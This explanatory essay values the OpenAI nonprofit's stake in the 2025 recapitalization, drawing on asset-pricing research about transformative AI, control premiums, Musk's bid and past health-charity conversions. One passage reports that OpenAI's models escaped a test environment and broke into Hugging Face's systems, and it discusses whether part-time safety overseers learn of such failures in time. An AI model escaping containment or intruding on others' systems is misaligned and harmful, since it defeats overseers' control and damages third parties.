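The adjusted probability already allows for risk, so an adviser who uses it should discount at the safe rate. A forecaster's estimate that OpenAI has a 2 percent chance of building transformative AI and keeping the profits makes no such allowance, so discounting at the safe rate will usually overvalue the claim. An adviser who takes an adjusted probability from an option formula and discounts at 12 percent will undervalue it.

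### What a dollar is worth after transformative AI

The adjusted chance of the good case was lower than the real one because investors value a dollar less when they are already doing well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives the general rule from finance theory that an asset's price is the average of *M* × *Y* over all possible futures. *Y* is what the asset pays in a given future, and *M*, the stochastic discount factor, is today's value of a dollar in that future.

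In the simplest version *M* depends on how much people consume:

*M* = (1 + *ρ*)^(−*t*) × (*C*_t/*C*_0)^(−*γ*)

*C*_t/*C*_0 is consumption in year *t* as a multiple of today's, *ρ* is impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When *γ* is 2, an extra dollar is worth a ninth as much to people if their consumption triples, and four times as much if it halves.

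A claim with a 2 percent chance of paying $5 trillion in year 15 has an expected payment of $100 billion. The next table shows how the claim's value today, in billions of dollars, depends on how most people are living when it pays. All values use impatience of 1 percent a year.

| Most people's consumption in year 15 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has grown 2% a year | 64 | 48 | 26 |
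| Has tripled | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Has fallen by a quarter | 115 | 153 | 272 |
| Catastrophe in which no claim pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is broad abundance, in which the charity receives trillions when most people need the money much less. In the third, the owners of AI capture the gains while others lose their jobs. The claim is then worth more than its expected payment, as if the discount rate were negative. Like fire insurance, it pays when people need money more.

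Most of the payouts on the nonprofit's old claim would probably have come in futures nearer the third row than the second. If competition passes the gains from transformative AI to customers, consumption rises but OpenAI's profits may never get far above the caps. A payout in the trillions requires one company to keep much of the gain. A company could still become that rich while everyone else also prospers, so an adviser would need to put a probability on each combination.

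### What interest rates imply

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from a simpler form of the rule, the Ramsey rule, which gives the real (after-inflation) interest rate on a safe loan. The formula is *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent implies an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31 percent. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a much higher rate to lend.

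The rate would be that high only after growth accelerated, so the last payments would lose the most value. Suppose growth is 2 percent for ten years and 30 percent after that. The investors' $100 in year 5 is worth $86 today, while the charity's $100 in year 15 is worth $19. The charity's share of the combined value is 18 percent, compared with 43 percent if growth had stayed at 2 percent. This example assumes safe payments of fixed size, but the nonprofit's claim would have grown with the company.

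Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less for years they may not live to see. In the formula, it increases *ρ*. This can also lead to double counting, because a scenario table may already include a catastrophe in which the claim pays nothing. With a 1 percent yearly risk, the correct deduction over 15 years is 14 percent, but an adviser who also adds a percentage point to the discount rate deducts about 26 percent.

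Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. They concluded that faster growth could either raise or lower share prices. If *σ* is 0.5, each extra point of growth adds two points to the discount rate, so a company whose profits only keep pace with the economy becomes less valuable when growth speeds up. For an AI company to become more valuable, its profits would have to grow much faster than the economy.

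In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real interest rates over 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in that period or that markets were badly underestimating it. Rates were still lower than Silicon Valley's growth expectations implied in March 2026, when Halperin discussed the reasons in an interview (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

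Andrews and Farboodi looked for investors' reactions instead. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured the yields on American government bonds from 30 trading days before to 30 after. Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should have raised yields. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. They found no significant change in yields around the other 13.

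Taken literally, their basic model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Multiplying by 30 releases gives 1.47 and 2.93 points, which they concede may seem surprisingly large. In an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi showed that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices, because money is useless after either. Nobody can therefore tell from a bond yield which outcome investors have in mind.

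The direction of the reaction matters more to the nonprofit's adviser than its size. A 0.1-point drop in the discount rate would raise the charity's share in the two-payment example by only 0.2 points. But an adviser who assumed that belief in transformative AI must mean a high interest rate would have contradicted the bond market's reaction.

### Why the models disagree

One explanation for the falling yields is that AI may make most savers poorer even as the economy grows richer. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modeled this in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The rate falls because workers who expect to lose their wages, and who can't invest in risky assets, save "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing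 power," according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

The return that investors demand on shares rises instead. In Maresca's model, the equity premium, which is the extra return on shares over safe debt, grows from 6 percent to over 20 percent. An adviser who saw a safe rate near zero and added the usual 6 points would discount an average company at about 6 percent, while the rate in the model is over 20 percent. In the two-payment example, the charity's share is 36 percent at a discount rate of 6 percent and 14 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

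A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result for interest rates. In that model, AI takes over all work when it arrives, and households receive its earnings in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. Everyone therefore wants to own capital beforehand, and nobody wants to lend, because a bond gives no claim on the AI's earnings. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition for capital. Owners of capital accept lower returns from production because ownership also gives them a share of the AI's future earnings.

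A valuer could easily misuse this result by adding a risk premium to the 16 percent and applying the total to shares in an AI company. In the model, the rate is high because bonds lack something that capital has. According to Blockworks, Maresca regards the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

Other models from 2026 fall between these ends, though they don't all measure the same thing. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer future productivity from large technology companies' spending. They expect long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three. For a company with a beta of 1, this raises a discount rate of 10 percent to 13.5 percent and lowers the charity's share from 28 to 22 percent.

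The rate may also change direction over time. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero finds that optimism about AI raises real interest rates while companies are building, but rates end up lower once the capital is in place. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), Fornaro and Wolf expect automation to move income from workers to people who spend less of it, which would weaken demand and lower rates in the medium run. There is some evidence of the building phase in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), where Horwich reports for the Minneapolis Fed that data center investment was pushing rates up, though lower housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. A claim that pays in 15 years would be discounted through both phases, so today's rate is not enough to value it.

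Bond investors may also distinguish between kinds of AI. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but bond yields can't confirm this.

An adviser who can't choose between the models should average the values they produce, not the rates. Suppose the adviser gives equal weight to safe rates of zero and 31 percent. A certain $100 in year 15 is worth $100 today at the first rate and $1.74 at the second, an average of $51. Discounting at the average rate of 15.5 percent gives $11.50. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about distant environmental benefits in 1998. Averaging the values favors whoever collects last, because the gap between the two methods'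 results widens with time.

### AI shares as insurance

Maresca's displaced workers can't buy shares. If they could, they might pay extra for shares in the companies about to replace them, as protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates how much extra. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and had AI agents produce the paper. He warns that one result, on households vetoing AI development, is incorrect as written, but the share price calculation doesn't use that result.

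Each year in the model there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. If one happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI stocks' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, and because total dividends also grow by half, the dividends from AI stocks more than triple. With *γ* at 4, a dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household as it would have been without the leap.

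| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

At a 1 percent chance of a leap, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. In a year without a leap, they earn about 6 percent on AI shares and 10 percent on other shares, and accept the lower return as the cost of insurance against a leap. If one leap in five leads to extinction, Chen finds that the price-dividend ratio for AI shares drops from 26.5 to 20.5, because the shares can't insure investors against extinction.

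Chen's model gives AI companies a low cost of capital and Maresca's gives an equity premium of over 20 percent, largely because they assume different investors set the share price. In Maresca's model, shareholders gain from AI and want a high return for holding an asset that pays when they are already rich. In Chen's, people who lose from AI can buy shares as insurance against lost wages, so they accept a lower return. Most shares belong to wealthy households, which favors Maresca's model, but many workers own some through pension funds. The public couldn't buy OpenAI's shares in October 2025, so the likely buyers of the nonprofit's claim were venture funds, technology companies and sovereign wealth funds, few of which needed insurance against lost wages.

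### Whose rate should count

The same payment can be worth very different amounts to a buyer, a charity and society. Suppose the nonprofit's old claim had an expected payment of $400 billion in year 15. A buyer who wants a 12 percent annual return would pay $73 billion for it. The claim is worth $192 billion to a charity with a 5 percent discount rate, and $325 billion at a social discount rate of 1.4 percent. If the company is worth $500 billion, those amounts are 15, 38 and 65 percent of its value.

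The law on fair market value points to the buyer's rate. Federal tax rules on deals between charities and their insiders use the usual standard, which is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Both are hypothetical, so a particular charity's patience is irrelevant. The valuer has to estimate the return that informed investors would require for a claim with that risk and payment date. Revenue Ruling 59-60, the tax authorities' 1959 guidance on unlisted shares, calls the choice of rate one of the most difficult problems in valuation and doesn't prescribe a rate.

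There is also a good economic reason to use the market's rate. If a charity can sell its claim at a price that implies an 8 percent return, and can earn 12 percent on other investments of equal risk, it would have more to give away in year 15 by selling the claim and investing the money. But this argument only holds if the charity can sell at that price, and there was no market for the above-cap claim.

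A charity's own rate depends on what it could do with the money and when. If a grant for Alzheimer's research today would prevent more suffering than the same grant in 2040, the charity should discount the later money, even if it isn't impatient. The Foundation also has almost all its wealth in one company. A diversified investor can ignore the risk that OpenAI alone will fail, but that failure would end most of the Foundation's work, which is a reason for it to use a higher rate than the market does. Its ability to wait for decades, with no heirs or retirement to provide for, is a reason to use a lower one. A small foundation among many that fund the same cause can care only about the average result, but one with more than $100 billion probably can't, because it would use up its best grants first and each extra dollar would do less good.

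Society's rate comes from the same Ramsey formula that Chow and colleagues used for interest rates, usually written as

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is again the growth of consumption, *δ* is the weight taken off future people's welfare because it comes later, and *η*, which replaces 1/*σ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists who use the formula to set policy treat *δ* and *η* partly as ethical choices. In his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government, Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1 percent, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out, and *η* at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, the discount rate is 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus chose values closer to what people's market behavior implies. With *δ* at 1.5 percent, *η* at 2 and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 5.5 percent. The charity's share in the two-payment example is 47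 percent at Stern's rate and 37 percent at Nordhaus's.

The case for a social rate is that the nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," many of whom will be alive when the claim pays out but can't bid for it now. But a low *δ* doesn't always produce a low rate. If transformative AI made everyone's consumption grow by 30 percent a year, even Stern's choices would give a rate of 30.1 percent, because the charity's money would go to people who no longer needed it.

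If AI's owners captured the gains, the people the nonprofit serves would be poorer when its claim paid, and the money would be worth more to them than it is today. Investors with large holdings in AI would be richer then and would value the extra money less. Both sides would therefore be better off if investors sold the charity some of their very largest payouts in return for something that pays in ordinary times. The recapitalization instead moved those payouts from the nonprofit to the investors. In Chen's model, the household is exposed to AI partly because it can't buy the founders' private shares, and the nonprofit's old claim was close to such a holding on the public's behalf.

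Chen suggests that governments could provide the missing insurance by taxing AI's owners after a leap. In his example, a very large leap raises output tenfold and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was. The household then consumes half as much as before if there is no transfer, but 3.5 times as much as before if the government taxes the owners at 30 percent, even if it wastes 27 percent of the revenue. A charity's claim on one company is much smaller than a tax on all of them, but it doesn't depend on a future legislature.

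A charity cannot use society's discount rate to set the price it charges a buyer. If investors would pay $73 billion for the claim, that is its fair market value, even if the board can show that the claim will do $325 billion of good. The charity's own discount rate matters when it decides whether to sell, because a willing seller can refuse. Directors who expected the claim to pay out when their beneficiaries most needed the money could have kept all or part of it and still met every fair-market-value requirement.

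## What control and the mission are worth

A charity that owns part of a company can have a right to some of the profits, a right to make some of the decisions, and a position that helps it pursue its purpose. Suppose a charity that protects a river owns a tenth of a chemical company and can veto its waste plans. Investors could easily price the tenth. They might also pay to remove the veto if it costs the company money. But the veto's benefit to the river has no market price, and the charity should sell the veto only if the payment would protect the river better.

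The OpenAI Foundation's power to choose directors comes from its Class N stock, not its 26 percent financial stake. As Aguilar and Bracy pointed out, it could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Before the recapitalization, it had full control with a stake of about 2 percent. Commentators sometimes confuse the stake with control. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, for example, treats the 26 percent stake as if the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

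### Control premiums and marketability discounts

A control premium is the extra amount a buyer pays per share to get enough shares to run a company. If shares trade at $100 and a buyer offers $130 each for all of them, the premium is 30 percent. In a November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, discussed what OpenAI's nonprofit should get for its control. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned premiums of 20 or 40 percent, and Chan Loui had also heard 40, but neither cited a study.

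Such figures mostly come from takeovers of listed companies, where the buyer may also be paying for cost savings from a merger, or may think the market has undervalued the shares. The data also leave out buyers who decided that control wasn't worth a premium. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales tried to isolate the value of control by comparing the price of a controlling block of shares with the market price just after the sale. In 393 sales across 39 countries, control was worth 14 percent of the company's equity on average. Country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil, and the American figure was close to zero.

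An adviser also has to decide what to apply the premium to. The table uses the October 2025 value of $500 billion and shows all amounts in billions of dollars.

| Premium applied to | Value before the premium | 20% premium | 40% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 percent stake | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| The 26 percent stake | 130 | 26 | 52 |
| The whole company | 500 | 100 | 200 |

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer gets control by buying most of the shares, so the control premium applies to those shares. The nonprofit controlled the whole company with a tiny capped stake, and no standard method exists for valuing that kind of control. Applying the premium to the whole company reflects the extent of the nonprofit's control, but few buyers would pay $200 billion for control alone, because the law limits how much they can take from the other owners.

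Chan Loui said the nonprofit's lawyers agreed in principle that it should receive a control premium. At that time OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control. By May 2025 the nonprofit was going to keep control, and OpenAI's lawyers rejected any valuation based on losing it. Neither position covers the partial loss of control that happened in October.

A marketability discount lowers the value of shares that the owner can't readily sell. Some studies compare the price of a listed company's ordinary shares with the price of identical shares that the buyer may not resell for a year or two. The older studies found average discounts of around a third, and these fell to perhaps 15 or 20 percent after American regulators shortened the waiting period in the 1990s. But the companies selling restricted shares were often small and short of cash, so buyers may have wanted a lower price anyway. Other studies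 compare the price of shares sold privately with the price when the company later lists, and find discounts above 40 percent. These studies include only companies that did well enough to list, so part of the apparent discount comes from the company's later success.

Some appraisers instead calculate the cost of insuring the shares until the owner can sell, using a put option, which is a right to sell at today's price. With a two-year wait and a risk-free rate of 4 percent, the put costs 18 percent of the share price under the Black-Scholes formula if volatility is 40 percent, and 28 percent if volatility is 60 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a put protects its owner against any fall in the price, while being free to sell doesn't, since the owner may sell too late.

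In an exchange, the discount can favor either side. If an adviser takes 35 percent off an old claim worth $200 billion because it was almost impossible to sell, and 15 percent off new shares worth $153 billion, both come to $130 billion and the exchange looks even. That is defensible if the shares are easier to sell. But the adviser has eliminated a $47 billion difference by choosing two percentages, and the published research supports almost any pair.

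### What the Foundation can still decide

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General lists most of the rights the nonprofit kept. The rule on removing directors comes from the company's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain describes it.

| Right | What the Foundation can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoint all of the company's directors and remove any of them | Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in 12 months by a two-thirds vote |
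| Approval | Refuse changes to the mission or the governance guidelines, a sale of the company or its material assets, new Class N stock, most new stock that votes on directors, and charter or bylaw changes aimed at Class N rights | Doesn't cover budgets, products or the choice of chief executive |
| Safety | Require precautions or halt the release of a model, through its safety committee | OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" |
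| Access | Use the company's research, models and staff without paying | Only what the mission reasonably requires, though the Foundation's board decides any dispute |

The size of the Foundation's stake also affects its control. When the exchange closed, other shareholders held 74 percent. Assuming one vote per share, they could remove a director if holders of about 90 percent of those shares agreed. With more than a third of all shares, the Foundation could have blocked such a vote alone. That would have taken another 7.3 percentage points, or about $37 billion at the October price. Aguilar and Bracy are right that the Foundation could sell its shares and still appoint the board, but other shareholders could then remove its appointees more easily.

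The right to free services is the easiest to price. If the Foundation used $500 million of staff time and computing a year (an invented figure), then at a 10 percent discount rate the right would be worth $5 billion, or 1 percent of the company.

Keeping control also costs the charity something, because investors pay less for a company that may put its mission ahead of profit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a law paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, takes its title from the ice cream maker. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 but left its social mission to an independent board, and the board and Unilever later fought in court over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. If investors expected similar conflicts to cost OpenAI 5 percent of a $500 billion value, the loss would be $25 billion, of which the Foundation would bear $6.5 billion and the other shareholders $18.5 billion.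 Control is therefore fairly cheap for the Foundation to keep, because other shareholders would bear most of the loss.

The value of control to the mission also depends on whether the Foundation uses it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but saw no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

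In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had been told about earlier, related failures. The committee's part-time directors can halt a release only if they learn of the danger in time, so an adviser who assumes they will catch every dangerous model will overvalue the right to halt releases.

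### What the nonprofit gave up

Until October 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, and its mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission is the sole consideration only in decisions about safety and security. On other matters, such as pricing, products and lobbying, the company's directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. Not For Private Gain called it especially regrettable that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

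The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern," and Microsoft's license excluded them. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI, or to subsidize access to it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) suggested that the nonprofit could also have handed the technology to a government. Since the recapitalization, the Foundation has had only its safety powers and the right to choose directors. The new agreement with Microsoft extended Microsoft's rights through 2032, including its rights to models built after AGI.

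This right had a financial value too. Chan Loui noted that the nonprofit had every reason to declare that AGI had arrived, since it would then own the technology, while Microsoft had every reason to deny it. Suppose Microsoft would lose $50 billion from such a declaration, and both sides put the chance of one at 20 percent. Microsoft should then have been willing to pay up to $10 billion to remove the risk, even if it did not care who governed AGI. Neither OpenAI nor the two states announced a price for the right, so it is unclear whether the 26 percent includes any payment for it.

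### Musk's offer for all the nonprofit's assets

The best-known price for the nonprofit's money and control together comes from the offer Musk's group made in February 2025. Toberoff (2025), a letter from Musk's lawyer to the board, proposed to buy all the nonprofit's assets for about $97.375 billion. The group, which included Musk's company xAI and several investment firms, expected to pay entirely in cash, and the deal would not depend on borrowing.

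Other terms made the offer much less firm. The group could first inspect the finances of the nonprofit and the business, including through an audit, and the results had to satisfy the group "in its sole discretion." The final price depended on further negotiation. The group had seen only limited financial information, and its price assumed that the nonprofit had complete control of its for-profit subsidiaries. The letter would expire on May 10, and the buyers' signature lines are blank in the copy filed in court.

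The board rejected the offer unanimously on February 14. Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. The company's lawyers told the bidders that the proposal was not in the best interests of the mission. OpenAI's lawyers, in their May letter to Bonta, cited a report that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

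Chan Loui thought the board had to take the bid seriously. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded just after the announcement, she argued that OpenAI had opened the market by saying it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest. The directors could still refuse if they doubted the financing, expected antitrust trouble or thought the sale would harm the charitable purpose. But if they accepted less from someone else, they would have to explain why $97.4 billion was not fair market value. She thought the bid set "kind of a floor" for the valuation.

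The bid from Musk's group did not set a floor on the price, because the charity could not count on selling at it: the group could have walked away after its inspection without paying anything. The group also had reasons to bid high. A high bid would make a competitor's restructuring more expensive, even if the group never expected to buy. And if xAI stood to gain $20 billion from a weaker OpenAI, the group could have overpaid by nearly that much and still come out ahead.

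The bid price also covered both the economic claim and control. If it included a control premium of 30 percent, the economic claim alone was worth $75 billion to the bidders. At the time, SoftBank was discussing an investment that valued the company at $260 billion. At that valuation, the option formula values the above-cap claim alone at $35 billion to $212 billion, depending on how the caps grew and whether volatility is 40 or 60 percent. The bid could therefore have been generous or much too low.

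The bid was more useful as a challenge to the figures in press reports, which had put the nonprofit's prospective stake at $30 billion to $40 billion. A competitor with access to lawyers and investors had now offered more than twice that in writing, and any adviser who defended the lower figures would have had to explain the difference. Musk's price was about 37 percent of the company at a $260 billion valuation, more than the 26 percent the nonprofit eventually received. But the nonprofit would have given up all its control to Musk's group, whereas in October it kept much of it.

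### Whether any payment can replace control

Some scholars of nonprofit law argue that the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose and position matter more than the price. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, warned that OpenAI's for-profit companies might put profit above the nonprofit's purpose if OpenAI did not follow the rules for charities, and urged government authorities to stay alert. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit mattered because it sat in the middle of a company building AGI, which she called "a position that is rare" rather than "a numerical amount."

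The open letter "Not For Private Gain" made the full argument against the earlier plan to end nonprofit control. Its signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Zingales and Bebchuk, who had studied control premiums and fairness opinions. They argued that the nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is much narrower than doing good in general. The nonprofit could pursue that purpose by directing one of the few companies likely to build AGI. If it sold that power, it could not buy comparable influence elsewhere, because none was for sale. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

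Grants are a poor substitute partly because so much money is hard to spend well. Wiblin said that foundations working on AI had struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that much of the work on AI policy can happen only inside governments. If the best $5 billion of grants would do most of the good that grants can do, another $95 billion would add little.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to Bonta that the charity can't steer AGI from a company that has fallen behind. They said that competitors without a charitable mission were spending tens of billions of dollars a year and might be the ones to control AGI if OpenAI didn't get new investment. The exchange could also make the nonprofit the best-resourced charity in history. After the exchange closed, the Foundation announced $25 billion of future spending on health and on technical protection against AI's risks, the second of which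 is close to its original purpose.

Chan Loui accepted part of this reply. She agreed that the nonprofit could not have stayed relevant on donations alone, and thought the board might reasonably conclude that it no longer had the power to direct a company with so many outside investors. But this is a reason to raise money, and it justifies giving up control only if investors would not pay otherwise. The open letter noted that OpenAI had complained to a court about its unfamiliar profit caps without explaining why simpler shares required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI later removed the caps and kept nonprofit control, which is good evidence that the letter was right on this point.

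A board's lowest acceptable price is the amount that would let it do as much good in other ways, so the word "priceless," which Chan Loui used in February, goes too far if it means that no sum could be enough. If nonprofit control cuts the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $100 billion of expected damage. If it cuts the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it prevents $10 billion. Nobody can measure the actual reduction, and it is near zero if the directors would never overrule management.

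The argument is therefore a good reason to hesitate before selling control, but an adviser can't use it to calculate how much to add to the price. In the October exchange, it applies mainly to the right to govern AGI, which the nonprofit gave up for no stated payment and can't easily buy back with the shares.

### What money is worth after AGI

Under the capped structure, OpenAI warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and advised them to think of an investment as similar to a donation.

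If money loses its use after AGI, a claim that pays mostly after AGI is worth less to a charity than one that also pays earlier. Suppose the old claim was worth $200 billion, with 80 percent of that value coming from futures with AGI, and the new package is worth $157 billion, with half coming from such futures. These percentages are invented. The table shows what each is worth to the charity, in billions of dollars, if a dollar after AGI does less for the charity's purpose than the market value implies.

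| Usefulness of a dollar after AGI | Old claim | New package |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | 157 |
| Half | 120 | 118 |
| None | 40 | 79 |

The new package is better for the charity if a dollar after AGI is less than about 47 percent as useful as the market value assumes. This is a serious argument for the exchange, and OpenAI's warning supports it, but it does not change the fair market value. A dollar of charity could instead become more useful if AGI makes most people poorer and concentrates wealth.

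The warning helps OpenAI less on control. A right to decide how people use AGI matters most after AGI exists, whatever happens to money. A charity that took the warning seriously would want to trade distant profits for money now and keep its right to govern AGI. The nonprofit exchanged the profits for shares but lost the right to govern AGI.

The Foundation is also spending its money slowly. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of a stake worth close to $200 billion. If the Foundation were subject to the rule for private foundations, it would have to spend about 5 percent, or $10 billion. Altman had predicted that OpenAI would have AGI, by his own standard, running internally before 2027. If he is right, the Foundation will spend nearly all its money after the period when, Wiblin argues,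 that money could do the most to shape the technology.

### Whether the warrant rewards speed

Not For Private Gain objected that because the warrant pays only after the share price rises tenfold, it gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution, and might bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models.

The option formula gives a rough estimate of what the Foundation would lose from a safety halt. Suppose the halt stops the company's growth for a year, volatility is 60 percent, and the warrant is a right to buy shares at ten times the starting price. The halt would then lower the value of ordinary shares by about 4 percent and the value of the warrant by about 11 percent. The Foundation would lose about $5 billion on its $130 billion of shares and, if the $26.8 billion in the tax filing is the warrant's value, about $3 billion on the warrant. Even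 without the warrant, the Foundation would have a large financial reason to hurry.

The old claim also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to avoid delay. It entitled the nonprofit to every dollar above the caps, so any growth in the caps during a delay would leave the nonprofit with less. But it had no date after which it became worthless.

The warrant can also reward risk. Suppose the share price is eight times its starting level just before the warrant expires. A cautious plan would keep it there, while a hasty release is equally likely to raise it to fourteen times the starting level or cut it to two. The average price is the same, so an ordinary shareholder should be indifferent. But the warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan and has an even chance of paying four times the starting price per share under the hasty one. If the warrant delivers free shares instead, the temptation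 to take risks near the threshold is even stronger, because a tiny rise in the price could bring the Foundation billions of dollars.

OpenAI can reply that the safety committee is not allowed to weigh any of this. The company's charter requires directors to ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" in safety decisions, and the Foundation is a stockholder. The rule helps, but a committee member could sincerely believe that more money for the Foundation would advance the mission, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that belief had affected a decision.

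A small change to the contract, extending the warrant's term by the length of any safety halt, would remove most of the extra pressure. In a one-year halt, the warrant would then lose about 4 percent of its value, the same as an ordinary share, instead of 11 percent.

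## Earlier charity conversions and contracts that avoid fixing a price

Other American charities exchanged growing businesses for money and shares before OpenAI's nonprofit did. From the 1980s, many nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit companies, and the law usually required them to leave the value of the business to charity. The California Health and Safety Code (2017), for example, requires a converting health plan to set aside its fair market value. By 2000, these conversions had created more than 134 foundations with over $15 billion, according to Grantmakers In Health. Some of the businesses later got a market price, which is a useful check on the earlier valuations.

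### How regulators priced the health charities

| Charity | First figure | Later figure | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million within a year | Let it convert |
| FHP | About $38 million (1985) | $135 million two years later | Approved the price, though the attorney general challenged it in court |
| Health Net | $108 million (1991) | $800 million to $900 million (1996) | Rejected the first valuation |
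| Blue Cross of California | $100 million in donations | $3.2 billion (1996) | Approved the plan, then reopened it |
| CareFirst | $1.3 billion (2001) | $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, an adviser's estimate (2003) | Refused the sale |

PacifiCare and FHP were health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide care through certain doctors for a flat fee. Their figures come from a 1996 article in The American Prospect by a campaigner at Consumers Union, a group that had fought these conversions for years. A later market value also includes growth and any new money raised since, so the gap is not all valuation error. But PacifiCare's value rose 125-fold in less than a year, which ordinary growth can't explain. According to the article, regulators sometimes counted only tangible property and left out a plan's name, subscribers and contracts with doctors.

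Outside bids for Health Net, California's second-largest HMO, showed that the proposed price was low before the deal closed. Its managers had proposed to take it over for $108 million, a value that the accounting firm Ernst & Young calculated under state guidelines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, a new charity would get $15 million in cash and the other $93 million over 15 years from Health Net's own earnings. If the installments were equal and carried no interest, the whole package was worth only $62 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

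That summer other companies offered $135 million, $200 million, $225 million and $300 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer*. The managers dominated the board, which showed no interest in the bids. The state said it couldn't force the board to consider them, but it did reject the managers' price. The charity received $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company, according to The American Prospect. The managers bought the other 20 percent for $1.5 million, and by 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million.

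The closest case to OpenAI's is Blue Cross of California. In the early 1990s it moved about 90 percent of its assets into a new company, WellPoint, and kept 80 percent of the shares. The public offering brought it $517 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Blue Cross called the plan a restructuring and argued that it owed nothing to a new foundation because the nonprofit itself had not converted. OpenAI's lawyers similarly told Bonta that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion.

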